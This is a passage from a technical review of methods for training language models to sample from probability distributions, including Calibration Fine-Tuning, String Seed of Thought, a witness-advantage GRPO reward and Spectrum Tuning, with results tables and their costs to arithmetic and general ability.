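The loss only works if no answer is the beginning of another. The model writes "10" as "1" followed by "0", so if "1" counts as a complete answer, "10" must be less likely than "1". Ending every answer with a stop token fixes this. "1, stop" and "1, 0, stop" differ after the first digit, so the model can give them equal probability. The prompts in these experiments also require answers in curly braces, and the closing brace has the same effect.

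Sometimes nobody can list every answer in the target distribution. For baby names, the researchers drew 200 names from American birth records for 2022 and used them as the target. A model that fit this sample perfectly would output only those 200 names, so for sampled targets like this one, they stopped training once the loss came within 20 percent of its minimum. They trained with LoRA, updating less than 0.1 percent of each model's parameters.

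An earlier experiment in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) used a different loss to train GPT-J, an early open model, to give each integer from 0 to 100 a probability proportional to its reward. The target was uniform, and the KL divergence from it fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Standard reward-maximizing training on the same task failed to match the distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) cites both experiments as attempts to fine-tune models for more varied output. The weighted loss is simpler than the 2023 one, but it requires knowing the target probabilities.

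### Numbers, names and invented people

Zhang and colleagues tested three older models: Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Before tuning, none of them produced every number from 1 to 10 in 1,000 attempts. After tuning, all three did, and the entropy of their answers was between 2.28 and 2.30, close to the maximum.

When asked for names, Llama 2 gave 490 different answers in 1,000 after tuning, up from 129. The other two models reached 442 and 479, and a real sample of the same size had 714. The paper calls this count "coverage". It resembles a yield but includes invalid outputs. Most of the names were not among the 200 in the training sample, so the models had not just memorized the list. Tuning made the answers more diffuse, but the results don't show whether each name appeared at its real rate, because the paper doesn't report that comparison for the tuned models.

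The models also learned something that carried over to new requests. Llama 2, after tuning on the ranges 1–10 and 1–100, gave nearly uniform answers for ranges such as 1–45 and for new wordings of the prompt. For a harder test, the researchers tuned each model on five of six kinds of task and tried it on the sixth. These are the results for Llama 2, averaged over the prompts for each task:

| Different answers | Untuned | Tuned on the other five tasks |
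|---|---|---|
| First names | 129 | 426 |
| Countries | 17.8 | 43.0 |
| Fruits | 45.0 | 60.5 |
| Days and dates | 14.3 | 22.5 |
| Numbers | 10.0 | 31.9 |
| Occupations | 192.7 | 313.3 |

The count rose in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task and hardly changed in the other, Mistral on dates. Training on the task itself still helped, especially for countries and fruits, but it requires a good list, which is not always easy to write. The researchers could think of only 17 occupations beginning with "A", while models never trained on occupations generated others, such as "aromatherapist" and "agronomist".

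Generating synthetic biographies is closer to a real use. The prompt asked for a fictional notable person, with a name, gender, date and place of birth, profession and achievements. Out of 1,000 biographies by the untuned Llama 2, 966 were of women, 764 of people born in 1985 and 284 of someone called Evelyn. After training on the six simple tasks, none of which involved biographies, the model produced four times as many different first names and three times as many birthplaces. The most common name appeared only 32 times, but 76 percent of the people were still women and 21 percent were still born in 1985. One of the five examples the researchers printed is a linguist called Robert Chomsky, born on December 7, 1928, who developed generative grammar. Apart from the first name, these details match the real linguist Noam Chomsky.

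General training on random choices made the biographies more varied but did not correct the gender balance. To correct it, Zhang and colleagues generated 210 sets of attributes with roughly balanced genders, birth years and birthplaces, and trained the model on those. The model then wrote 487 biographies of women, 478 of men and 34 of non-binary people. This is the paper's clearest evidence about frequencies, because the model produced the right proportions only after it was trained on them.

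The researchers checked for side effects with MT-Bench, in which another model grades answers to conversational questions, and found minimal differences between tuned and untuned models. They did not separately test arithmetic, where the largest losses later appeared.

### Targets on a tree of tokens

The released training data from 2024 contains only uniform targets. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues extended the idea to mathematical distributions of many shapes and called the method Calibration Fine-Tuning. Each training prompt names a distribution and its parameters, such as a Gaussian (bell curve) with a given mean and spread, and asks for exactly one random number from it. Known formulas supply the target probabilities, so the training data takes almost no effort to make.

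The method has two versions. The first, with *soft targets*, works out the correct probability of every possible next token. A program lists the valid answers, splits them into tokens, adds a stop token to each and arranges them in a tree, in which answers with the same beginning share a branch. If $p$ is the text so far, the target for the next token $v$ is the share of the remaining probability that lies along that branch:

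$$q(v\mid p)=\frac{\text{total probability of answers that begin with }p\text{ followed by }v}{\text{total probability of answers that begin with }p}$$

Take a uniform number from 1 to 10, written digit by digit:

| Text so far | Target for the next token |
|---|---|
| nothing | "1": 0.2; each of "2" to "9": 0.1 |
| "1" | stop: 0.5; "0": 0.5 |
| "10" | stop: 1 |
| any of "2" to "9" | stop: 1 |

The token "1" needs a probability of 0.2 because it begins two answers, 1 and 10. After it, the model should stop half the time and write "0" half the time, which gives each answer $0.2\times 0.5=0.1$. If the model instead chose evenly among the nine possible first digits, it would produce 1 and 10 only 5.6 percent of the time each, and every other number 11.1 percent of the time. If the tokenizer stores "10" as a single token, each of the ten answers has its own first token, with a target probability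 of 0.1.

At each point in the tree, the loss is the KL divergence between the target and the model's next-token probabilities. For the model with nine even digits, this is $0.2\ln 1.8+0.8\ln 0.9\approx 0.033$ at the first digit and zero everywhere else. The sum of these divergences over the tree, each weighted by the chance of reaching that point, equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole answers. In practice, the program draws one answer from the target and averages the divergences along its path. Averaging gives short answers slightly more weight, but the best possible model is the same as for the 2024 loss.

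The second version uses *hard targets*. Each time a prompt comes up, a program draws a fresh answer from the target distribution, and the model trains on it as if it were the one correct response. Over many draws, each answer appears in proportion to its target probability, so the average loss is again $-\sum P(y)\ln Q(y)$, apart from the adjustment for length. This method needs no tree and runs on standard fine-tuning software. But a single draw reveals little about the target distribution, so Baldelli and colleagues used 32 draws per prompt and trained for 1,988 steps instead of 189.

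The program approximates continuous distributions because a tree can hold only finitely many answers. It cuts each distribution off at the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles, selects up to 1,001 numbers with at most five decimal places for soft targets (16,384 for hard targets), and gives each number the probability of the interval around it. The probability beyond the cutoffs goes to the two end values. Moving this probability barely changes a bell curve but distorts distributions in which extreme values are fairly common.

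### How accurately the tuned models sample

Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 instruction-tuned Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The training set had 1,988 prompts from 24 families of distributions. They held back another 12 families for testing. Some resembled the training data, such as a Gaussian cut off at both ends, while others were new, such as a mixture with four separate peaks. For each of 36 test prompts, they collected 1,000 independent answers at temperature 1. They measured the answers' Wasserstein distance from the target distribution and divided it by the width of the target's middle 90 percent to compare distributions on different scales.

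On this measure, the error fell by a median factor of two to four. For Qwen3-14B on the new families, it fell from 0.25 to 0.10 with soft targets and to 0.12 with hard targets. With hard targets, all 12 models did better on familiar families with new parameters than on new families. For GPT-OSS-20B, the error on these familiar families fell from 0.77 to 0.05. With soft targets, eight of the 12 models had a larger error on the familiar families than on the new ones. The tuned models are still not exact samplers, since 1,000 true draws from a bell curve would have an error of only about 0.012.

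A single absurd answer can dominate the Wasserstein distance. For example, the untuned GPT-OSS-20B once answered with a number on the order of $10^{31}$ when the target had a mean of 1. Baldelli and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those in the tree, which fell roughly tenfold after tuning. The improvement persisted when they turned the request into a question, put the parameters in a different format, or added an irrelevant sentence about the weather. For every model, the tuned version with its worst wording was closer to the target than the untuned version with its best.

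The choice between soft and hard targets matters less than the amount of training. When the researchers retrained four models on soft targets for 2,016 steps, the same number as in the hard-target runs, the accuracy of the two methods was statistically indistinguishable. Training on soft targets reaches about the same next-token accuracy in a tenth of the steps, typically in about two minutes on four data-centre GPUs, but nobody tried hard targets with fewer steps.

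### Temperature and random strings as alternatives

Changing the temperature requires no training, so it is a natural baseline. Baldelli and colleagues ran the untuned models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For Qwen3-14B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.21, about twice the error of the tuned versions. At temperature 3, no model gave valid numbers more than 30 percent of the time. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, which no user could do, the untuned model beat both tuned versions only for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the twelve models.

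With some models, a prompt can do considerably better. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string first and then use it to choose an answer. Models often do this by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. For example, the characters in "k7Qz" have the codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the model plays scissors if 0, 1 and 2 stand for rock, paper and scissors.

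The string doesn't have to be very random, because the sum evens out the biases of its characters. Suppose the characters are independent, there are $M$ options, $M$ is a prime number, and the remainder of character $i$ has a total variation distance $d_i$ from uniform. Misaki and Akiba show that the distance for the final choice is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}2d_i$$

With three options and ten characters, each with $d_i=0.25$, the bound is about 0.0007. In a real model, the characters are not independent, and the model can also make arithmetic mistakes.

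The method still improved the measured results. On a coin that should land heads 30 percent of the time, GPT-4o without the method always gave the more likely side, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.117 from the target distribution. The method reduced this to 0.010. For DeepSeek-R1, which writes long reasoning before it answers, the divergence fell from 0.070 to 0.0015, about the same as a random-number generator over 100 draws. On real, open-ended user prompts from *NoveltyBench*, the method raised DeepSeek-R1's number of distinct answers from 3.4 to 5.3 out of eight, and also raised its quality-weighted score.

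Baldelli and colleagues found the prompt much less reliable in the models they tested. On six of the new distribution families, it reduced Qwen3-14B's error from 0.25 to 0.16, while fine-tuning with soft targets reduced it to 0.08. Only 60 percent of Qwen3-14B's prompted answers were valid numbers, and fewer than 8 percent were for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The test was hard for the prompt because turning a string into a draw from an arbitrary curve takes far more arithmetic than choosing between heads and tails, and the models had at most 2,048 tokens to do it in. Misaki and Akiba had also warned that the prompt may fail in models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters. It may well be good enough for a large reasoning model choosing from a short list, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it makes every answer longer and slower.

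### From numbers to words

More surprisingly, training on numbers alone changed how the models answered in words. Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 requests such as "Name a random city" and sampled each 100 times. The share of distinct answers rose significantly in 8 of the 12 models. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 11 percent to 49 percent with soft targets and to 36 percent with hard targets. It fell in Qwen3-0.6B and both Llama models, including from 53 percent to 18 percent in Llama 3.2 1B.

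After training with soft targets, the average number of first tokens that held 90 percent of Qwen3-14B's probability rose from 3.5 to 536. This count includes tokens that lead to wrong answers, so it overstates the gain.

Training made answers more varied, but not always at the right frequencies. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B originally said Wednesday 80 percent of the time. After either kind of training, its most common answer still came up about 40 percent of the time, almost three times the uniform rate of one in seven. Another test was taken from *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), a study of how 11 models sample from 15 distributions. In this test, the model writes a medical quiz question with four options and must place the correct one evenly among A, B, C and D. The total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.28 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B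 with soft targets, but did not change for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.07 to 0.19 for Llama 3.2 3B.

The 2024 method is a useful comparison because its loss has the same optimum and only the training data and settings differ. Baldelli and colleagues reimplemented it and tested it on their numerical benchmark. It improved three of four models, but the KL divergence from the tree targets was still 2.7 to 5.7 times that of Calibration Fine-Tuning, despite about seven times as many training steps. They attribute the gap to the method's uniform targets, which never require a model to learn the shape of a distribution.

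They then ran the comparison on the 2024 tasks. For each test, the older method used training data from five of the six kinds of task, while Calibration Fine-Tuning used only numbers. The score is the entropy over the valid answers divided by its maximum, so a score of 1 means that all valid answers are equally likely.

| Evenness over valid answers | Untuned | 2024 method, trained on the other five tasks | Calibration Fine-Tuning, soft targets |
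|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Each method scores higher on two models, and the margins of error overlap. That is a good result for training on numbers alone, because the older method's training included closely related tasks in the same format. But if a developer can list the answers, training on that list works best, with scores of 0.95 to 0.99.

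Both methods also led to more answers from outside the lists. For Gemma 3 12B, the share of answers on the list fell from 91 percent to 73 percent with the 2024 method and to 76 percent with Calibration Fine-Tuning. Two of the six lists are incomplete, so some answers outside them are valid. Answers outside the other four lists are errors.

### What the training costs

The drawbacks vary so much between models that an average would hide them. Each table cell gives the values before training, after training on soft targets, and after training on hard targets. Sampling error is measured on the 12 new families. The *NoveltyBench* score combines variety with quality, and general ability is estimated from small samples of standard tests. The last column gives the share of quiz questions whose answers a program could read.

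| Model | Sampling error | NoveltyBench score | General ability | Readable quiz questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.31 / 0.24 / 0.21 | 2.64 / 1.65 / 2.04 | 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.31 | 48 / 0 / 13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 / 0.18 / 0.17 | 2.80 / 3.14 / 3.09 | 0.45 / 0.39 / 0.45 | 85 / 99 / 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 / 0.15 / 0.16 | 2.92 / 3.56 / 3.32 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 / 0.14 / 0.12 | 3.38 / 3.84 / 3.73 | 0.65 / 0.68 / 0.64 | 100 / 98 / 100 |
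| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 / 0.10 / 0.12 | 3.39 / 4.10 / 3.85 | 0.68 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.59 / 0.24 / 0.29 | 2.30 / 2.56 / 2.53 | 0.39 / 0.33 / 0.35 | 20 / 62 / 94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.37 / 0.24 / 0.18 | 2.33 / 3.03 / 2.78 | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.57 | 100 / 77 / 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 2.17 / 2.86 / 2.68 | 0.68 / 0.71 / 0.70 | 100 / 98 / 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 / 0.10 / 0.12 | 2.27 / 2.86 / 2.62 | 0.72 / 0.68 / 0.74 | 100 / 64 / 100 |
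| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.5 / 0.34 / 0.26 | 2.56 / 2.39 / 2.47 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.32 | 14 / 0 / 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.17 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 3.39 / 3.13 / 3.18 | 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.46 | 95 / 100 / 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 / 0.15 / 0.11 | 3.79 / 2.18 / 2.62 | 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.39 | 100 / 21 / 35 |

(A few extreme answers account for the huge initial errors of the Llama models.)

General ability fell in most of the smaller models, although many of the differences are within the margin of error of about 0.04. Several of the larger Qwen and Gemma models improved slightly. Most models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, which suggests that the training did not flatten their probabilities everywhere.

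GPT-OSS-20B is the exception among the larger models. On real user requests from *NoveltyBench*, training with soft targets raised its number of distinct answers in ten from 4.9 to 8.6 but lowered its score from 3.6 to 2.0. The automatic judge may explain part of the drop. Baldelli and colleagues describe a request for the best car of 2023 in which the judge gave the original model a high score for answers that mostly repeated two cars. But for the same request, one tuned version suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", which does not exist.

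The clearest loss is in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the average score of the 12 models fell from 0.65 to 0.53 with soft targets and 0.55 with hard targets. Under strict marking, which also requires the right answer format, it fell from 0.49 to 0.32 with soft targets and 0.41 with hard targets. The researchers reported accuracy for four models separately, on 100 problems each:

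| GSM8K accuracy, % | Untuned | Soft, 189 steps | Soft, 2,016 steps | Hard, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 48 | 69 | 68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the cause is training on short answers with no written reasoning. Many models have learned to solve problems by reasoning at length, and thousands of bare-number examples may teach them to stop. This is plausible for GPT-OSS-20B, which lost almost all its ability to solve these problems. But it can't be the whole explanation: Qwen3-1.7B lost 21 points after 189 steps of training on short answers and had none of that loss after 2,016 steps of the same training. The researchers also did not train a model on short answers that involve no randomness, which would have separated the effect of brevity from that of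 the targets.

They recommend an ordinary random-number generator whenever the distribution is written down and the user needs exact draws, since it takes less compute and makes no errors. They consider fine-tuning useful when a request only implies a distribution, such as a request for a random city, and someone would otherwise have to list the valid answers by hand. Yet the evidence of correct frequencies is weakest for these requests, as the results for weekdays and quiz answers show. Other researchers have therefore looked beyond mathematical formulas for targets, to the probabilities that a model can already state and to data from people.

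## Training a model to sample the distribution it can state

When told to answer A 70 percent of the time, GPT-4o always answers A, yet it writes down roughly 0.7 and 0.3 when asked for the probabilities. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared sampling with description on five targets, from a fair coin to an uneven choice among five options. With eight of the prompts, the model gave one draw per call. Over 200 calls per target, the average total variation distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the prompt. With two other prompts, the model gave the whole distribution at once, as a list of 20 examples or as probabilities, and the average distance was 0.03 for both.

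The prompt had already given the model the target distribution, so the good descriptions show only that it understood the request. A program can then sample from the stated distribution, as in verbalized sampling, so training is worth considering mainly when each call has to produce one answer by itself. The lists of 20 don't solve that problem. They had the right proportions, but the model put the items in nearly the same order every time, and its answers collapsed again when the researchers asked for a list of one.

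### Where the draw goes wrong

GPT-4o's internal probabilities are wrong before the software draws a token. On the 70/30 target, the odds in favour of A were about 2.5 million to 1, compared with about 665 to 1 without any instruction about frequencies. Asking for a mixture therefore made the model favour A more strongly. Turning the 2.5 million to 1 odds into 70/30 would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

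Written reasoning did not help much either. One of the eight prompts told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and choose the option whose range contained it. On the 70/30 target, A's range was 0 to 0.7, and the model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65. It applied the rule correctly 200 times and so answered A each time. On two of the five-option targets, its answer usually did not match the number it had written.

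Instruction tuning makes the problem worse. Across five targets, the average distance was about 0.2 for three base models, but 0.34 for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.45 for Mistral 7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned ones had none, so a second test kept the prompt fixed and added varying fractions of the weight changes from tuning to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them, and to 0.52 with the changes scaled up by a quarter. Further training on code, without instructions, did not cause a similar increase.

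Newer and larger models share the weakness. Five more models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were tested on the same five targets. Answers given one at a time missed the target by more than 0.2 in 21 of the 25 model-target combinations, while lists of 20 answers never missed by more than 0.05.

### Supplying the random number

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, separates the two steps of a draw, getting a random number and converting it into an answer. The researchers first asked Qwen3 and Gemini models for digits, decimals and numbers from a bell curve, with 1,024 independent calls per target distribution. The outputs failed every statistical test of whether they matched the target, with p-values below $10^{-41}$.

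They then put a genuinely random number between 0 and 1 into each prompt as a seed. Suppose the seed is 0.639 and the model must choose evenly among seven colours. It multiplies 0.639 by 7, gets 4.47, drops the decimals and takes colour number 4, counting from zero. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for ten digits this way, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the bell curve, which needs harder arithmetic. Passing means that the test found no mismatch in 1,024 answers, so small errors could remain. When the models had to invent their own seeds, they favoured certain ones and the bias came back. Misaki and Akiba's random strings partly avoid this problem.

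Code tools can fail in the same way. Gemini wrote correct code for drawing a number but usually didn't set a seed, and the tool's answers were not random. The researchers suspect that the environment started every call from the same hidden seed. Telling the model to take its seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

The same study shows how an attacker could exploit biased draws. Three Gemini models played a guard who was supposed to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability. An attacker who knew the guard's habits would pick the server inspected least often. This attack would succeed 75 percent of the time against a guard who chose evenly, but 96.6 to 99.9 percent of the time against these models.

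### A separate reward for each answer

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to sample directly from a distribution. Each training prompt describes a distribution, such as a biased coin, and asks for one outcome. A program computes the target probability of each outcome from the named distribution and its parameters. Despite the paper's title, the training never uses probabilities that the model has written.

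Arabi and colleagues checked whether the untrained model knew the target by using a separate prompt that described a random process and asked for the name and parameters of its distribution. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name and closely matching parameters, except for the coin, where the model only had to give the two probabilities. The model was correct for 90 to 100 percent of targets in five of the six families.

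This check is lenient because the question already contains the parameters. A model can answer "geometric, p=0.551" even if it can't work out how often a 3 should appear. In a separate test on unfamiliar families, the model listed outcomes with their probabilities, and the readable lists had a median distance of 0.71 from the target. Some of that error arose because each list had only five entries, but the model was still much better at naming a distribution than at stating its probabilities.

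The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and makes the above-average answers more likely. A single score for how well the whole group matches the target would be the same for every answer, so subtracting the average would leave nothing to learn from. Arabi and colleagues therefore score each answer $x_i$ separately:

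$$A_i=2\,\bigl(P(x_i)-\hat Q_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the target probability of that answer and $\hat Q_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the *other* answers in the group. They call this score the witness advantage. An answer scores higher if it is too rare in the group and lower if it is too common.

Suppose the targets for a, b and c are 50, 30 and 20 percent, and a group of six contains a, a, a, b, c and one invalid answer. For each a, two of the other five answers are also a, so its score is $2(0.5-0.4)=0.2$. The b scores $2(0.3-0)=0.6$, the c scores 0.4 and the invalid answer scores 0. The average is 0.27. Subtracting this average from each score leaves 0.33 for b, 0.13 for c, −0.07 for each a and −0.27 for the invalid answer, so the update favours b and c.

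Over many groups, the other answers contain $x$ with frequency $Q(x)$, so the average score of $x$ is $2(P(x)-Q(x))$. Before the subtraction of the group average, the expected update is therefore

$$2\sum_x\bigl(P(x)-Q(x)\bigr)\nabla Q(x)=-\nabla\sum_x\bigl(Q(x)-P(x)\bigr)^2$$

This is gradient descent on the squared distance between the two distributions, which is zero only when they match. The squared distance is a special case of *maximum mean discrepancy*, whose "witness function" gives the score its name. Subtracting the average adds a slight push towards fewer different answers, which moves the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation with groups of 64. The training also includes a KL penalty.

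The size of the score matters for rare outcomes. When Arabi and colleagues kept only its sign, training worked about equally well on most families of distributions but failed on Zipf distributions, which have a few common outcomes and many rare ones. The final median distance on those was 0.60 with only the sign and 0.10 with the full score.

### A coin that lands heads once in 200 flips

One of the prompts describes a coin with a 0.005 probability of heads. The untrained model gave heads a probability of 0.678, which is far too random for this target. A group of 64 samples would contain about 43 heads and 21 tails. Each head would score $2(0.005-42/63)=-1.32$ and each tail $2(0.995-20/63)=1.36$, or −0.88 and 1.80 after subtracting the group's average. Training reduced the probability of heads to 0.041, which is still eight times the target.

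Arabi and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the model. Someone who can only collect answers needs a lot of them:

| What the samples should show | Flips needed |
|---|---|
| At least one head from a correct coin, with 95% probability | 598 |
| A difference between 4.1% and 0.5% heads | about 200 |
| A difference between 1% and 0.5% heads | about 1,800 |
| The rate of a correct coin to within a fifth of its value | about 19,000 |

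The first figure is the smallest $n$ for which $0.995^n$ falls below 0.05. The last comes from setting the usual 95 percent margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{0.005\times0.995/n}$, equal to 0.001. For the 1 percent coin, 1,800 flips give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The paper used 500 draws per target for most of its tests, and a correct coin flipped 500 times would show no heads at all 8 percent of the time.

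Errors on such rare outcomes barely change total variation. A model that always answers tails is 0.005 from this target, while the trained model is 0.036 away. The rare outcome's rate therefore needs a separate check if it matters.

Groups of 64 are also too small to teach this rate. With a correct coin, 73 percent of these groups contain no heads, and a group of identical answers produces no update. When a single head does appear, its score after subtraction is −0.012, so the update makes heads even rarer. Without the KL penalty, never answering heads would be the best policy for any group size up to 101. The penalty moves the probability of heads back towards the original 0.678. For a model that could set this probability freely, the paper's penalty weight of 0.02 would lead to about 2 percent heads with reverse KL, or 6 percent with forward KL. The penalty may therefore explain why heads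 remained too common.

### Familiar and unfamiliar distributions

The main run used 80 targets from five families and took about one GPU-hour. Arabi and colleagues measured *excess* total variation, which subtracts the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. They compared the result with supervised training on the exact target probabilities, as Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues did. The first two rows leave out the Zipf targets. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

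| | Untrained | Supervised | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Excess distance, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Excess distance, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU, % | 58.4 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| IFEval, % | 51.2 | 28.1 | 52.8 |

Supervised training matched familiar families more closely but badly damaged the model's other abilities. The comparison is not quite fair, because the supervised run had no KL penalty, used a learning rate five times as high, and was not tuned to preserve those abilities. Zhang and colleagues' lighter training had barely changed conversation quality.

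Methods without training did worse on the new families. The best of them set a separate temperature for each target, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, and reached 0.478. Verbalized sampling reached 0.518 at best, although its developers expect it to work better with much larger models. Four larger untrained models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.63 and 0.72, worse than the small one. Rewarding variety without a target raised the excess distance on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663.

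The improvement on new families was uneven. The distance fell from 0.61 to 0.14 for the logarithmic series, which resembles the geometric distribution used in training, but only from 0.65 to 0.56 for the hypergeometric distribution, and it did not fall for the number of empty boxes when balls land at random. As a control, Arabi and colleagues trained a model on a single geometric target. Its average distance on the new families was 0.397, almost as good as the main run's 0.376, even though it ignored the parameter in the prompt and did worse than the untrained model on two of the five families. Much of the average gain can therefore come from learning one common shape instead of how to follow descriptions. The results for new parameters are better evidence that the model uses the information in the prompt.

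The prompts for new families also listed the valid outcomes. Without the list, about three quarters of the typical improvement remained, but training can lower the share of valid answers. On hypergeometric prompts in the original format, which had no list, that share fell from 64 to 40 percent. The distance measure excludes invalid answers, so it does not reflect this drop.

Training on simpler choices worked better. With prompts that stated the colours in an urn or the spread of opinion in a country, training cut the excess distance from 0.33 to 0.04 for urns and from 0.26 to 0.03 for opinions. MMLU fell by 2.1 points. When the researchers removed the probabilities from the test prompts, and the model had to infer them from the urn's contents or the respondent's country, the distance still fell from 0.31 to 0.11.

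### When the stated target is wrong

A model's error has two parts. If $P$ is the true distribution, $S$ the one the model states and $Q$ the one it samples, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,S)+\mathrm{TV}(S,Q)$$

Training a model to sample from the distribution it states reduces only the second part. That is enough when the first part is zero, as when the prompt supplies the correct probabilities and the model copies them. If the stated distribution is wrong, a model that samples from it perfectly will reproduce its errors.

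In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o answered 100 opinion questions as 100 simulated respondents. Its answers were on average 0.46 away from real American survey results, partly because the simulated respondents' answers hardly varied. In a smaller test that repeated each respondent-question pair 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the pairs. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions reduced the distance to 0.36 without any training. When GPT-4o instead described the whole population's answers in one call, the distance was 0.22.

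A model trained to sample that description perfectly would still be 0.22 from the real results on average. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, the distance was 0.34, still smaller than the simulated respondents' 0.49. Without survey data from a population, nobody can tell how far off the description is or correct it.

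## Fine-tuning on many kinds of varied human and random data

Training on samples from a real distribution can correct a model's inaccurate estimate of it, even if nobody has worked out the exact probabilities. Training on exact probabilities requires a formula or a complete list of answers for each request. Samples are easier to find, and a model trained on enough different distributions might learn to match a new one from its description alone. Spectrum Tuning (Sorensen et al.) fine-tuned base models on tens of thousands of sets of samples, including survey answers, film ratings, haikus and coin flips.

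They applied the method to Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each resulting model with its base version and the developer's instruction-tuned version.

### The training collection

The data collection, Spectrum Suite, draws on more than 40 sources and covers more than 90 tasks. Many tasks record how individual people differ, for example in their opinions, film ratings or judgments of whether a comment is hateful. Others are sets of interchangeable texts, such as haikus, quiz questions and American baby names. A program generated more data by simulating coin flips and card draws and by sampling from mathematical distributions.

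Every task is formatted as a description followed by a series of outputs, each with an input if it needs one. For one person's film ratings, each input is a film and each output is a rating. The suite has about 50,000 such sequences, about 39,000 of them for training. The largest training task has 7,452 sequences of votes from Polis, an online forum where people agree or disagree with one another's statements.

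The test tasks come from sources that the training data doesn't use, but some resemble the training tasks. The models train on American opinion surveys and are tested on the World Values Survey, and they train on draws from weighted lists and are tested on drawing balls from an urn. Good results therefore show that the training carries over to new data, but are weaker evidence that it carries over to entirely new kinds of task.

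### How single samples teach a distribution

For each training sequence, a program shuffles the examples and places them after the description, in a text of up to 1,024 tokens. Only the outputs and the end marker after each one count towards the loss. In a fifth of the sequences, the program leaves out the description, and the first output doesn't count because the model has nothing to predict it from.

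Each output is one draw from the target distribution $P$, so, as with the hard targets in Calibration Fine-Tuning, the average loss is lowest when the model's distribution $Q$ equals $P$. Suppose each answer is a single token and $z_c$ is the model's score for answer $c$. After a sample $y$, gradient descent pushes that score by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbf 1[c=y]-Q(c)$$

where the first term is 1 for the sampled answer and 0 for all others. Averaged over many samples, the push is $P(c)-Q(c)$. An answer that turns up more often than the model expects gains probability and one that turns up less often loses it, until the two distributions agree.

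This argument requires fresh samples. A model that saw the same sequence many times could lower its loss by memorizing which answer came next, and would end up giving that answer all the probability. Sorensen and colleagues therefore train for only one epoch (one pass through the data).

### Before and after the first draw

One of the test prompts describes an urn with 1 red, 2 blue, 4 orange and 6 yellow balls and asks for the colour of a ball drawn at random. Before the first output, the model has only this description, so its best prediction assigns probability in proportion to the number of balls of each colour, which gives an average loss of 1.20. A model that gave yellow 97 percent and each other colour 1 percent would have an average loss of 2.49, even though yellow is the best single guess.

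If someone returns each ball to this urn after drawing it, earlier draws provide no new information. They do when the mix is unknown. Suppose the description gives only the four colours, and every possible mix is equally likely. After $n$ draws, of which $k_c$ were colour $c$, the correct probability that the next ball has that colour is

$$\frac{k_c+1}{n+4}$$

Here are the predictions for the draws yellow, orange, yellow, yellow, blue, yellow:

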